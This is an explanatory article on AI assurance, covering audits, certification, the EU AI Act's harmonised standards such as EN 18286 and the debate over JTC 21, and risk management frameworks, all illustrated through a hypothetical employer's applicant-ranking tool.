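# Standards, audits and risk management frameworks for assuring AI systems

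## What it means to assure an AI system

AI assurance means giving people justified confidence that a claim about an AI system, or about the organisation behind it, is true. The claim might be that a diagnostic tool misses few tumours, or that a company checks its software for bias before using it on people. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring, evaluating and communicating, and traces the word "assurance" to accountancy. According to *Mind the Gap*, an overview from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), governments rely on assurance to some extent whether or not they plan to legislate on AI. The overview also describes the field as nascent, with audit frameworks and the criteria for approving auditors still changing.

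A hypothetical employer receives 20,000 job applications a year. Reading them at five minutes each would take almost 1,700 hours, roughly one person's working year, so the employer buys a tool that ranks applicants, and its recruiters read from the top of the list. If the tool misranks one applicant in a hundred, it misranks 200 people a year. The EU AI Act classifies tools that filter applications and evaluate candidates as high-risk (Annex III, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), so they must meet its strictest product rules. A July 2026 amendment postpones those rules for hiring tools (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The European Commission gives a similar real-world example of an employment agency whose caseworkers may rely heavily on a ranking system to get through large volumes of work.

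### Who is who

The company that sells the tool is its provider. In the European Commission's online text of *Article 3* of the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its authority, and the applicants are neither provider nor deployer. One organisation can be both, for example an employer that builds its own ranking tool. Such an organisation is meant to go through the questions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) once for each role.

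Assurance practitioners also classify assessors by their relation to what they assess. They usually take their terms from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies. The first party provides the thing being assessed, or is itself the thing being assessed. A second party has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. A consultant who audits the organization that hired them, on its behalf and under its control, still counts as a first party. The standard's examples of second parties include regulators as well as buyers and consumer groups.

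Researchers who write about AI audits often define second and third parties differently from ISO/IEC. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes paid contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second parties and keeps "third party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, require only that the assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. So a certifier that a developer hires to check its tool can be a third party under the ISO/IEC definition, provided the developer does not control the certifier, but not under the definition in *Addressing the regulatory gap*. Anyone who reads "independent third-party audit" in a sales brochure has to find out which definition the writer meant.

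Accountability differs from assurance, though people often confuse the two. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public administration scholar Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens acknowledges a dispute over whether sanctions belong in the definition, but includes them because the possibility of a sanction, even one that nobody ever imposes, separates being held to account from volunteering information. He later softens "sanctions" to "consequences" because an ombudsman without formal powers can still get results, sometimes through another body that has them. Transparency alone is not accountability under this definition, since an employer could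 publish an excellent audit of its ranking tool without having to answer to any forum.

### Measurements, audits, certificates and licences

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation that runs it. For example, *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) reports that AI models preferred résumés with White-associated names over résumés with Black-associated names in 85% of tests. This measurement is alarming, but it does not establish whether a particular employer's tool meets a given standard.

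ISO/IEC define an audit as a process of gathering and objectively evaluating relevant information about something to determine how far it meets specified requirements. Someone has to set these requirements before the audit begins, because an assessor who decides what counts as a pass after seeing a result, such as 85%, is not auditing against specified requirements.

Ordinary usage is much looser. In *Types of assurance in AI and the role of standards* (2021), the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) complained that people say "audit" both for checking a system against a standard, which it calls compliance assurance, and for asking an open-ended question about how a system works, which it calls risk assurance. CDEI puts the "bias audit" in the open-ended group. Testers submit two equally good CVs, one with a white British-sounding name and one with a South Asian-sounding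 name, and compare the results. By the ISO/IEC definition, this becomes an audit only once someone has decided which result is a failure. Kim and colleagues instead use "audit" for examining a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment and punitively, while assurance also covers the process that produced the system and tries to improve it along the way. They treat the audit as one major element of assurance, and on that point they agree with the other definitions.

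A certificate is a third party's written statement that something meets specified requirements, while a declaration is the same statement made by the provider. ISO/IEC use the term conformity assessment for all the ways of arriving at such statements, including the testing and auditing that precede them. Certifiers may hold accreditation, a formal recognition that they are competent and impartial. ISO/IEC caution that a statement of conformity does not by itself give a contractual or legal guarantee. However, a law can give legal effect to following a standard. EU law, for example, presumes that whoever follows certain official standards meets the legal requirements those standards cover.

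A licence gives permission. The nearest definition is permission to market or use a product for stated purposes or under stated conditions, which PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, reproduces from an older edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary. Operating without a legally required licence breaks the law, whereas a company without a voluntary certificate has only left something unproved. Permission can also depend on a certificate, as in CDEI's example of British doctors, who must receive a certificate of completed training before they practise.

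### A chain of five links

Assurance can hold someone accountable for an AI system only if it has five parts: a claim, a criterion, evidence, a judgement, and a consequence if the judgement is unfavourable. In the employer's case, the provider claims that the tool treats equally qualified men and women alike. The criterion is the largest acceptable gap in treatment, the evidence is test results on applications, and an auditor judges whether the gap is within the limit. If it isn't, someone makes the employer repair the tool or stop using it.

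Most of this model comes from accounting. *The five elements*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), starts with three parties: a practitioner who gives the conclusion, a responsible party who answers for the information, and intended users who rely on the report. ICAEW's sourcebook adds a subject matter, suitable criteria, sufficient evidence and a written report. The consequence is not on the accountants' list and comes from Bovens. Each of the five links can fail while the others look sound.

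Under the AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider specifies in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If a recruiter asks a general-purpose chatbot to pick the ten best job applications, but its provider has never said anything about ranking applicants, an auditor has no provider's claim about that use to test. The provider may have good evidence that the chatbot is secure and polite, but that evidence doesn't show whether it ranks applicants well.

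Without a criterion for passing, people can interpret a test result as they like. If the tool shortlists 12% of the men who apply and 10% of the women, those figures alone don't determine whether it passes. The UK government's guide raises the question of whether some bias is acceptable in a bias audit, and states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". CDEI doubted that any single concept of fairness would be accepted in all contexts, so somebody has to choose one. If nobody does so before the test, the employer can pick one once the results are in.

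Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors of hiring tools often fail to substantiate their claims about reducing bias, as *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) recounts. The same research showed that a tool can disadvantage a group even when its inputs don't include applicants' sex or race. The wording of the CV is one likely route, because De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the representations language software builds from occupational biographies encode gender, and that this carries through to later inferences.

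Enron, an American energy company, had accounting standards to follow and books to inspect, but its auditors misjudged its accounts and approved them before it went bankrupt in 2001. *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, quotes a congressional report on the concerns this raised about auditors' role in approving corporate accounts. Congress responded by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) finds clear precedent for the same problem in other kinds of audit, where the audited company selects, pays or employs its auditor.

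That paper also mentions audit findings that a company keeps behind a nondisclosure agreement. The employer could commission a careful audit, learn that its tool marks down older applicants, file the report and carry on as before. The claim, criterion, evidence and judgement would all be sound, but the audit would have no consequence. Kim and colleagues write that AI audits rarely achieve the accountability they implicitly aim at. Citing Birhane and colleagues, they partly blame auditors' narrow attention to model outputs, which keeps auditors from understanding the organisation around the model. That may well be right, but a better-informed report would change nothing at this employer unless it reached someone with the power to act on it.

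### Where the model comes from, and where AI strains it

This approach to assurance comes from two fields, financial auditing and product safety. In financial auditing, a standard-setting body writes the rules and an independent professional checks a company's accounts against them, so that investors can trust the figures. In the United States, a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees both the private body that sets accounting standards and the board that supervises auditors. Much of this system was created after disasters such as the crash of 1929 and the Enron affair. NTIA judges it relatively effective but notes that it has critics. In product safety, ISO/IEC's vocabulary began as a handful of terms for certifying traditional manufactured goods. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI systems, despite their importance, now get less rigorous outside scrutiny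 than consumer products or company accounts do.

AI fits the inherited model badly in at least two ways. To begin with, its behaviour varies with context. A kettle that passes its test in a laboratory will boil water safely in almost any kitchen. Nobody can reason like that about a ranking tool, because bias in generative AI, as *Fairness Is Not Enough* concludes, depends on the particular system and the particular setting. A tool that treats applicants for warehouse jobs evenly might not do so for engineers. It may also change under the auditor's feet: Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or its surrounding software and as users change what they do with it. They want audit findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse when the conditions no longer hold. (Ordinary products vary too, of course. A car's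 safety depends a good deal on its driver. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that a provider's test results can't tell the employer everything it needs to know about its own 20,000 applicants.)

Providers and deployers also share control of an AI system, often with several other companies. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) describes hiring systems built from the contributions of data vendors, model developers, platform companies and employers, where the organisation with legal responsibility may not have technical control. This can happen through system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a language model's answers. Each organisation along the chain can add its own, and, as *Position is Power* (2025) notes, deployers and users will often be unaware of what the others added. Suppose the provider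 instructs the model to favour candidates with steady careers, and the employer instructs it to favour those currently in work. Each instruction might seem harmless alone, but together they could rank parents returning from leave much lower, even though neither company wrote an instruction about parents.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how a risk can arise from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only in use, while commercial confidentiality keeps suppliers from sharing what they know with companies further down the chain. As a result, companies tend to take responsibility only for the components they directly control, a pattern that *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also describes.

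What to do about it is contested. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm, while still holding the system's user responsible. Brundage and colleagues would start with the developers of the most capable models, because improving those models benefits everything built on them. They add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited too. This order is reasonable, but their proposal excludes companies that only deploy AI, including the employer. They accept that somebody must also assess systems where they are in use.

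### Who could hold the employer to account?

The employer's own board is the nearest candidate. ICAEW allows for assurance inside a single organisation because it counts the managers who run an operation and the board ultimately responsible for the organisation as separate parties. Many companies formalise this separation in the three lines model, which distinguishes the staff who run a process from those who oversee its risks and from the internal auditors who check both. The board can switch the tool off immediately or replace the head of recruitment. But it may not act, because it has to hear about the problem first and it doesn't work for the applicants.

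The employer's customers can ask for evidence of good practice and take their business elsewhere if they dislike the answer, but they don't use the ranking tool and may not know it exists. The employer has more leverage as a customer of the provider, because it can demand test results before signing the contract. That leverage holds the provider accountable to the employer, but leaves open who holds the employer accountable.

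A certifier could examine how the employer manages its AI and refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. The effect on the employer depends on who wants to see the certificate. ISO notes that certification is a legal or contractual requirement in some industries, but an employer under no such requirement can do without it.

Enforcement is action by a public authority or a court to detect, stop, punish or remedy a breach of law. A regulator has the legal power to act whether or not the employer volunteers. But somebody must first notice the breach, and a regulator with thousands of employers to watch may never look at this one.

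The rejected applicant has the strongest reason to ask questions but little evidence. The UK government's principles for AI include contestability and redress, which means that people harmed by an AI decision should, where appropriate, be able to challenge it. But the applicant sees only her own rejection email. She may not know that software ranked her, and she cannot see how it treated the other 19,999 applicants, so she cannot check for a pattern of discrimination. To get an answer, she needs a court or regulator to act as her forum, and most of the evidence she would want to present there belongs to the employer and the provider.

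## How technical standards are written and gain legal force

A court or regulator hearing the rejected applicant's complaint needs a criterion for judging the ranking tool, and legislation often doesn't contain one. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks to an "acceptable" level but doesn't define that level. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, discusses this gap. EU legislators left such details to technical standards, which are documents in which a recognised body sets out agreed terms, methods or requirements.

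### What a standard can contain

A terminology standard defines words, as the ISO/IEC vocabulary does for "audit" and "third party". It contains no requirements to pass or fail, but people who mean different things by "bias" will test for different things. A test method standard describes how to measure something, so that two laboratories examining the same product get the same result. It may not specify which results are good enough. A product requirement standard does, for instance by limiting the flammability of children's toys. A management system standard specifies how an organisation should run itself: which policies to adopt, who is responsible for what, and which records to keep.

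Product requirements are easiest to check objectively when they specify a numerical limit and a fixed test method. A laboratory can set fire to a teddy bear and time the flames, and a second laboratory should get much the same result. An auditor of a management system can verify that the provider of the ranking tool has a written procedure for bias testing and that its staff followed it last month. Whether the procedure is good enough is a matter of judgement, and even a good procedure doesn't guarantee a fair tool. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a long-time participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company can tick all the boxes and "the harm may still be there".

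The European Commission reviews standards against a checklist that favours requirements an outsider can verify. Tests should be reproducible, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. A management system standard fits the last criterion badly, but one was needed because the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

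### The committees and the Commission's request

ISO and IEC run a joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, whose subcommittee SC 42 writes international AI standards. Its European counterpart is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. Experts apply to join JTC 21 through one of these national bodies.

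European committees can adopt international standards whole, and the Commission prefers to build on them where they fit the law. The Commission ruled out SC 42's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, for the Act, partly because its concept of "risk" differs from the Act's.

Since 1985, EU legislators have written "essential requirements" into law, and the Commission has asked the standards organisations to supply the technical detail. The Commission requested standards for AI in May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law. The request covered ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

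By September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the first request with one that matched the final text of the Act but kept the same ten areas. It set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away, which the committee also missed.

### EN 18286, from draft to Official Journal

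The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. ("EN" marks a finished European standard and "prEN" a draft.) The standard covers how a provider governs, documents and controls its AI systems over their life cycle, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*.

JTC 21's working groups draft the standards. Shrishak told Corporate Europe Observatory that a draft often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so companies with an internal policy on the subject can submit it and set the draft's framing. Commission officials attend as observers and don't vote or draft, but in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with, among other things, how detailed the technical requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

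A finished draft normally goes through two rounds of voting. In the first, the public enquiry, anyone can comment through a national standards body, and the national bodies vote. The committee then deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a formal vote on the final text. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC shortened this procedure for the AI Act standards. If the enquiry vote is positive, CEN and CENELEC can publish the standard without a formal vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The boards also asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts. Two weeks earlier the boards had postponed all new proposals unconnected with the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union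 Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary, and said they had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses. Even so, under the shortcut, if an equality body pointed out a real flaw during the enquiry, the committee could agree and still publish the flawed text. The Commission's review would then be the only remaining chance to stop it from gaining legal effect.

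The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026. The Commission then cited it in the EU's Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and the citation took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

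### What the presumption of conformity gives

Before the citation, providers could choose whether to follow EN 18286, but following it had no special effect under the Act. The law now presumes that a provider that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

The company that sells the ranking tool first has to find out what the standard covers. Every cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act, and for EN 18286 the main one is Article 17, on quality management. The company then sets up its procedures as the standard describes and keeps the records. According to the European Commission, the presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, so if an authority later questions the company's quality management, the company can point to EN 18286 and the authority has to prove that the company falls short.

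The authority can still win by showing that the company did not follow the standard in practice, for example because it wrote procedures but never used them. It could also show that the company breached Article 17 despite following the standard, although that is harder. If the standard itself is deficient, a member state or the European Parliament can formally object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

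(There is a legal wrinkle here. The Commission's 2025 request describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, which set requirements for the AI system itself. Article 17 concerns the provider's organisation. The Commission nevertheless treats Article 17 as a provision for which a standard can give the presumption, and it examined ISO/IEC 42001 on that basis.)

A provider doesn't have to use the standard, but if it meets the Act in another way, it has to demonstrate compliance without relying on the presumption. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has observed that in practice a harmonised standard can be the only way a company can show that it complies.

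The presumption also covers only what the standard covers. If the ranking tool marks women down, EN 18286 gives its provider no presumption of having met the Act's separate rules on data and bias. The standard doesn't help or bind the employer as a deployer, because it is written for organisations that provide AI systems. If the employer's recruiters never look past the first page of the ranking, the employer can't defend itself with the provider's quality management system, and a rejected applicant can't use that system to hold the employer to account.

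### The standards still in draft

The remaining AI Act standards were still in development in early December 2026. The draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, had reached national standards bodies by July, when Slovenia's body issued it (iTeh Standards, *prEN 18282*, 2026). There is also a draft on risk management, prEN 18228. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment only in October (Napolitano, *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, 2026).

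CEN and CENELEC had aimed to make the key standards available by the end of 2026. EN 18286 took more than eight months from the start of its enquiry to adoption. At that pace, the bias standard would be adopted in the summer of 2027, after the Commission's request expires on 28 February. The Commission may therefore have to extend or replace the request again. Providers have some time left, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules and the Act takes full effect only in 2028.

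The draft standard on bias is the one that matters most to the rejected applicant. According to Napolitano, it requires providers to identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination listed in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, providers must choose a fairness measure, justify the choice and set the tolerated error before they test. They record all this in a "bias profile" within the technical documentation. The draft requires them to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes.

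Providers have to choose because the measures conflict. In Napolitano's example, 100 applicants with blue shoes and 100 with red shoes apply for a job, and 50 of the blue group and 20 of the red group are qualified. Suppose the tool has the same error rates for both groups, finding 80% of the qualified people and wrongly recommending 10% of the unqualified people. It recommends 45 blue applicants, of whom 40 (89%) are qualified, and 24 red applicants, of whom 16 (67%) are qualified. Blue applicants are therefore almost twice as likely to be recommended, and a recommendation is more reliable for them. A provider could recommend equal shares of both groups, but the error rates would then no longer be equal. Engineering cannot remove the conflict as long as the groups differ in this way and the tool makes mistakes.

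The draft requires the provider to set a criterion before testing but lets the provider choose it. An auditor could objectively check whether the provider set its tolerance in advance and stayed within it, but whether the provider chose the right measure is a moral and political question.

### Who sits on the committee

Critics of JTC 21 object to private committees having so much say over fundamental rights. Earlier harmonised standards dealt mainly with the safety of products such as toys and medical devices, where engineers had an obvious claim to expertise. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation asked how anyone can technically translate human rights into standards. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), proposed that the Commission's scrutiny board check each bill of this type to ensure it does not delegate lawmaking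 to standards bodies.

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own from online sources, including LinkedIn profiles. It found 143 people who said they took part. Of these, 54 represented corporations and 24 consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) represented academia and think tanks, and 13 (9%) represented civil society. The list included four current employees each from Microsoft, IBM and Huawei. Euronews (2025) also reported the group's figures for national bodies, where 56% of the AI experts in France, 50% in the United Kingdom and 58% in the Netherlands represented corporate interests.

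The number of people a company has in a working group matters because the groups decide by consensus. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that people from seven countries had raised their hands to voice very similar opinions, and that they all had the same line manager. Consultants don't have to declare who pays them.

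The Commission has given two different accounts of JTC 21's membership. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) acknowledged that industry still made up the majority, called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, and put the number of registered experts at more than 200. But in February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts, citing a questionnaire that the committee's own inclusiveness group had launched in March 2025.

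Neither count is reliable. Corporate Europe Observatory identified at most about seven in ten of the members, and people who advertise their committee work on LinkedIn may not be typical. The questionnaire relied on how people described themselves, and a freelance consultant with corporate clients might well have ticked "independent". Its results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform, where outsiders can't check them. The Commission says it holds no official statistics. The membership may also have changed during 2025. A published list of names and employers would be far better evidence than either survey.

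The Commission's defence of industry's role is partly persuasive, because companies know how the systems work and will have to apply the standards. Standards bodies could copy the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, but the Commission objects that this would exclude AI providers altogether. It also notes that it funds other interests, including an average of €1.37 million a year to the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 to the trade unions for all their standards work, not only on AI. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286, and that ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning.

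This defence works better for cybersecurity than for fairness. Engineers can explain which measures of fairness conflict, but their expertise gives them no special authority to choose one. The bias draft, however, leaves that choice to each provider rather than the committee. Napolitano objects that the bias profile stays between providers and the authorities, so the people affected have no right to see which kind of fairness a company picked, but a perfectly balanced committee could have written the same draft.

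### Two judgments and an Ombudsman

The EU's Court of Justice has twice considered the legal status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which began as a dispute over crushed stone for a building in Ireland, the Court treated these standards as part of EU law even though private organisations write them. It stressed that the Commission must subject those organisations' work to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations wanted free access to toy safety standards. The Court held that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people should be able to read the law that applies to them.

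The Commission reads the second judgment narrowly. A standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so in the Commission's view the duty to disclose doesn't cover drafts, minutes or lists of participants. On this reading, the public gained a right to EN 18286 in October 2026 but has no right to the working papers behind prEN 18283. (Standards bodies still sell their texts, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 as a paid download.) The Commission also argued that releasing drafting papers would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

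Corporate Europe Observatory took the matter to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations, minutes and working documents, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Commission had told the group that it was "not responsible" for what the standards bodies produce or how they produce it. Anjinho opened an inquiry that September with a letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In it, she found the Commission's statement hard to reconcile with the case law.

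The Commission replied in February 2026 that the quotation was incomplete. It accepted responsibility for monitoring the process and reviewing the result, but not for the technical content. It also said it didn't hold the committee's minutes or know the experts' employers, though several of its officials can log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents. In April, Anjinho noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the Court had never ruled on whether the public may see documents from the drafting stage. She asked for a meeting about the Commission's legal means of demanding more openness.

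Anjinho decided the case, number 1974/2025/MIK, on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's summary of the decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and is working to involve more of civil society. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. Her office announced the decision two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

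The complainant thus lost on the main charge and won only a request, which the Commission can legally ignore. The Commission might still comply, since Bovens observed that ombudsmen can get results without formal powers. It had already proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012. The proposal includes new transparency and inclusiveness requirements, according to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), but the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

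### If the standards fail

Article 41 of the Act also lets the Commission bypass the private committees by issuing its own technical rules, called common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. Under the version adopted in 2024, the Commission may do this if, for example, the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or don't adequately address fundamental rights. There must also be no suitable standard already cited or likely to be cited within a reasonable time. Common specifications are more binding than standards because a provider that departs from them has to justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

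Common specifications would put a public body in charge of the text, as many of JTC 21's critics want, but the European Commission would have to find the technical knowledge that it says only industry can bring. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it wasn't planning any common specifications. It preferred to support JTC 21 and, if necessary, fill gaps with guidance, which carries no presumption of conformity. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its review.

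## Risk management frameworks

EN 18286 sets no limit on how many applicants a ranking tool may wrongly reject, and the drafts on bias and risk leave such limits to the provider. Organisations usually settle such questions with a risk management framework, a general procedure for working out what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what to do about it. Most frameworks are voluntary, and a company can follow one without any outside check.

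### The common process

The employer begins with the context: what the ranking tool is for, who uses it, whom it affects, and how much risk the employer will accept. It then identifies what could go wrong. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written mainly for government departments, offers questions in nine categories for this step. One question is whether any variable in the data could stand in for a protected characteristic such as sex, as a gap in employment might.

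In the analysis step, the employer estimates how likely each problem is and how serious it would be. AI projects often have little historical data, so the toolkit recommends combining it with tests of the model, expert judgement and trials. The employer then evaluates the risks by comparing these estimates with the limits it set at the start.

The employer needs to treat any risk above the limit. It can avoid the risk by not using the tool, reduce it by having recruiters read some of the low-ranked applications, transfer it to someone else such as an insurer, or accept it. The last step is monitoring, and the employer repeats the earlier steps when the model, the data or the use changes.

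ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, uses roughly these names for the steps. ISO/IEC 23894 keeps its structure and adds guidance specific to AI, including on typical sources of risk. The enterprise risk management framework from COSO, a US committee sponsored by five accounting, finance and auditing associations, starts from company strategy. It is meant to let a board weigh all of a company's risks together, from a biased hiring tool to a factory fire.

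The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides its AI Risk Management Framework into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and culture, and supports the other three. Organisations "map" the context and risks, "measure" the risks, and "manage" them by deciding which to treat first and how.

| Step | ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 | COSO | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Scope, context and criteria | Strategy and objective-setting | Map |
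| Identification | Risk identification | Performance | Map |
| Analysis | Risk analysis | Performance | Map and measure |
| Evaluation | Risk evaluation | Performance | Manage |
| Treatment | Risk treatment | Performance | Manage |
| Monitoring | Monitoring and review | Review and revision | Measure and manage |

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says that NIST released version 1.0 in January 2023 and is now revising it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The notice doesn't list bias among the topics to remove. The framework is voluntary, though some US laws give companies that follow it a legal defence.

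NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or sector. It issued one for generative AI in July 2024. A second, for critical infrastructure such as power grids, was only a concept note in April 2026, and the September version of NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed it as one. (US agencies have begun to call AI "super intelligence".) NIST's Cyber AI Profile has a similar name but adapts the institute's separate Cybersecurity Framework, as *Jana Farmer and Yusef Abutouq Cybersecurity Insight* explains. None of these profiles is about hiring.

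### Risk to the firm and risk to people

The frameworks differ less in their steps than in whose losses they count. Suppose the ranking tool wrongly rejects 1% of the employer's 20,000 applicants, and each of those 200 people loses $5,000 in earnings before finding another job. The applicants lose $1 million a year. Suppose also that the employer's lawyers see a 2% chance each year of a claim that would cost the company $500,000. (All these numbers are invented.) The usual way to compare uncertain losses is the expected loss:

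expected loss = probability × size of the loss

For the employer, that is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000 a year. The harm to applicants is a hundred times larger. (The $1 million overstates the loss to society as a whole, because someone else usually gets the job, but the 200 people still bear it.)

Whether the employer should add a safeguard depends on whose losses it counts. Having recruiters double-check the low-ranked applications might cost $100,000 a year and halve the number of wrong rejections, which would save the applicants $500,000. If it also halved the chance of a claim, the employer's expected cost would fall by $5,000. A manager who counted only the company's losses would correctly calculate that the check costs more than it saves, and would turn it down. At a 2% chance of a claim, the claim would have to cost $50 million for the company's expected cost to equal the applicants'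 loss.

Some treatments reduce one kind of risk but not the other. If the employer insures itself against discrimination claims, its own risk falls, but the tool still rejects the same 200 people. Another example, which the UK government's toolkit lists under "transference", is warning end users that they rely on the system's output at their own risk. The warning may make a recruiter more careful, but it may also just shift the blame.

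ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and COSO's definition also refers to an organisation's strategy and objectives. The UK toolkit defines a risk as a possible future event that "affects your objectives". NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) describes draft guidance on fitting technology risks, including AI, into enterprise risk management. The guidance would have organisations express these risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms". An executive can then compare a biased hiring tool with a late delivery, but a $1 million loss to applicants counts only to the extent that it harms the company's finances, mission or reputation.

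An employer can reply that treating applicants fairly is one of its objectives. ISO 31000 allows that, and many companies would sincerely adopt such an objective. The applicants' losses then count, but the board decides how much and can change its mind in a year of poor results.

Other frameworks start with the people affected. The *AI and data protection risk toolkit* from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, covers risks to individuals' rights and freedoms. NIST's AI framework covers risks to individuals, organisations and society, so an employer that follows it should at least record the harm to job applicants.

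The wording of an organisation's risk register, the list where it records its risks, often shows whether it is managing risks to people or risks to itself. "The tool may mark down older applicants" describes a risk to people, which the employer can remove only by fixing the tool or no longer using it. If the entry instead reads "The company may face an age discrimination claim", it describes a risk to the firm, and the employer could reduce that risk with better insurance, a quick settlement or a good lawyer.

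### Why the Commission turned down ISO/IEC 42001

This distinction explains why the European Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard to which organisations can seek certification, as a way to satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, on quality management. The Commission concluded that the standard and the Act differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for.

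The Commission's published explanation is short, but the two texts make the reasoning fairly clear. ISO/IEC 42001 uses ISO's general definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty. An organisation sets its own objectives for AI and manages whatever might affect them. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and a provider's quality management system exists to ensure that its products comply with the law. The company that sells the ranking tool could therefore manage AI well by its own objectives and still sell a tool that breaches the Act.

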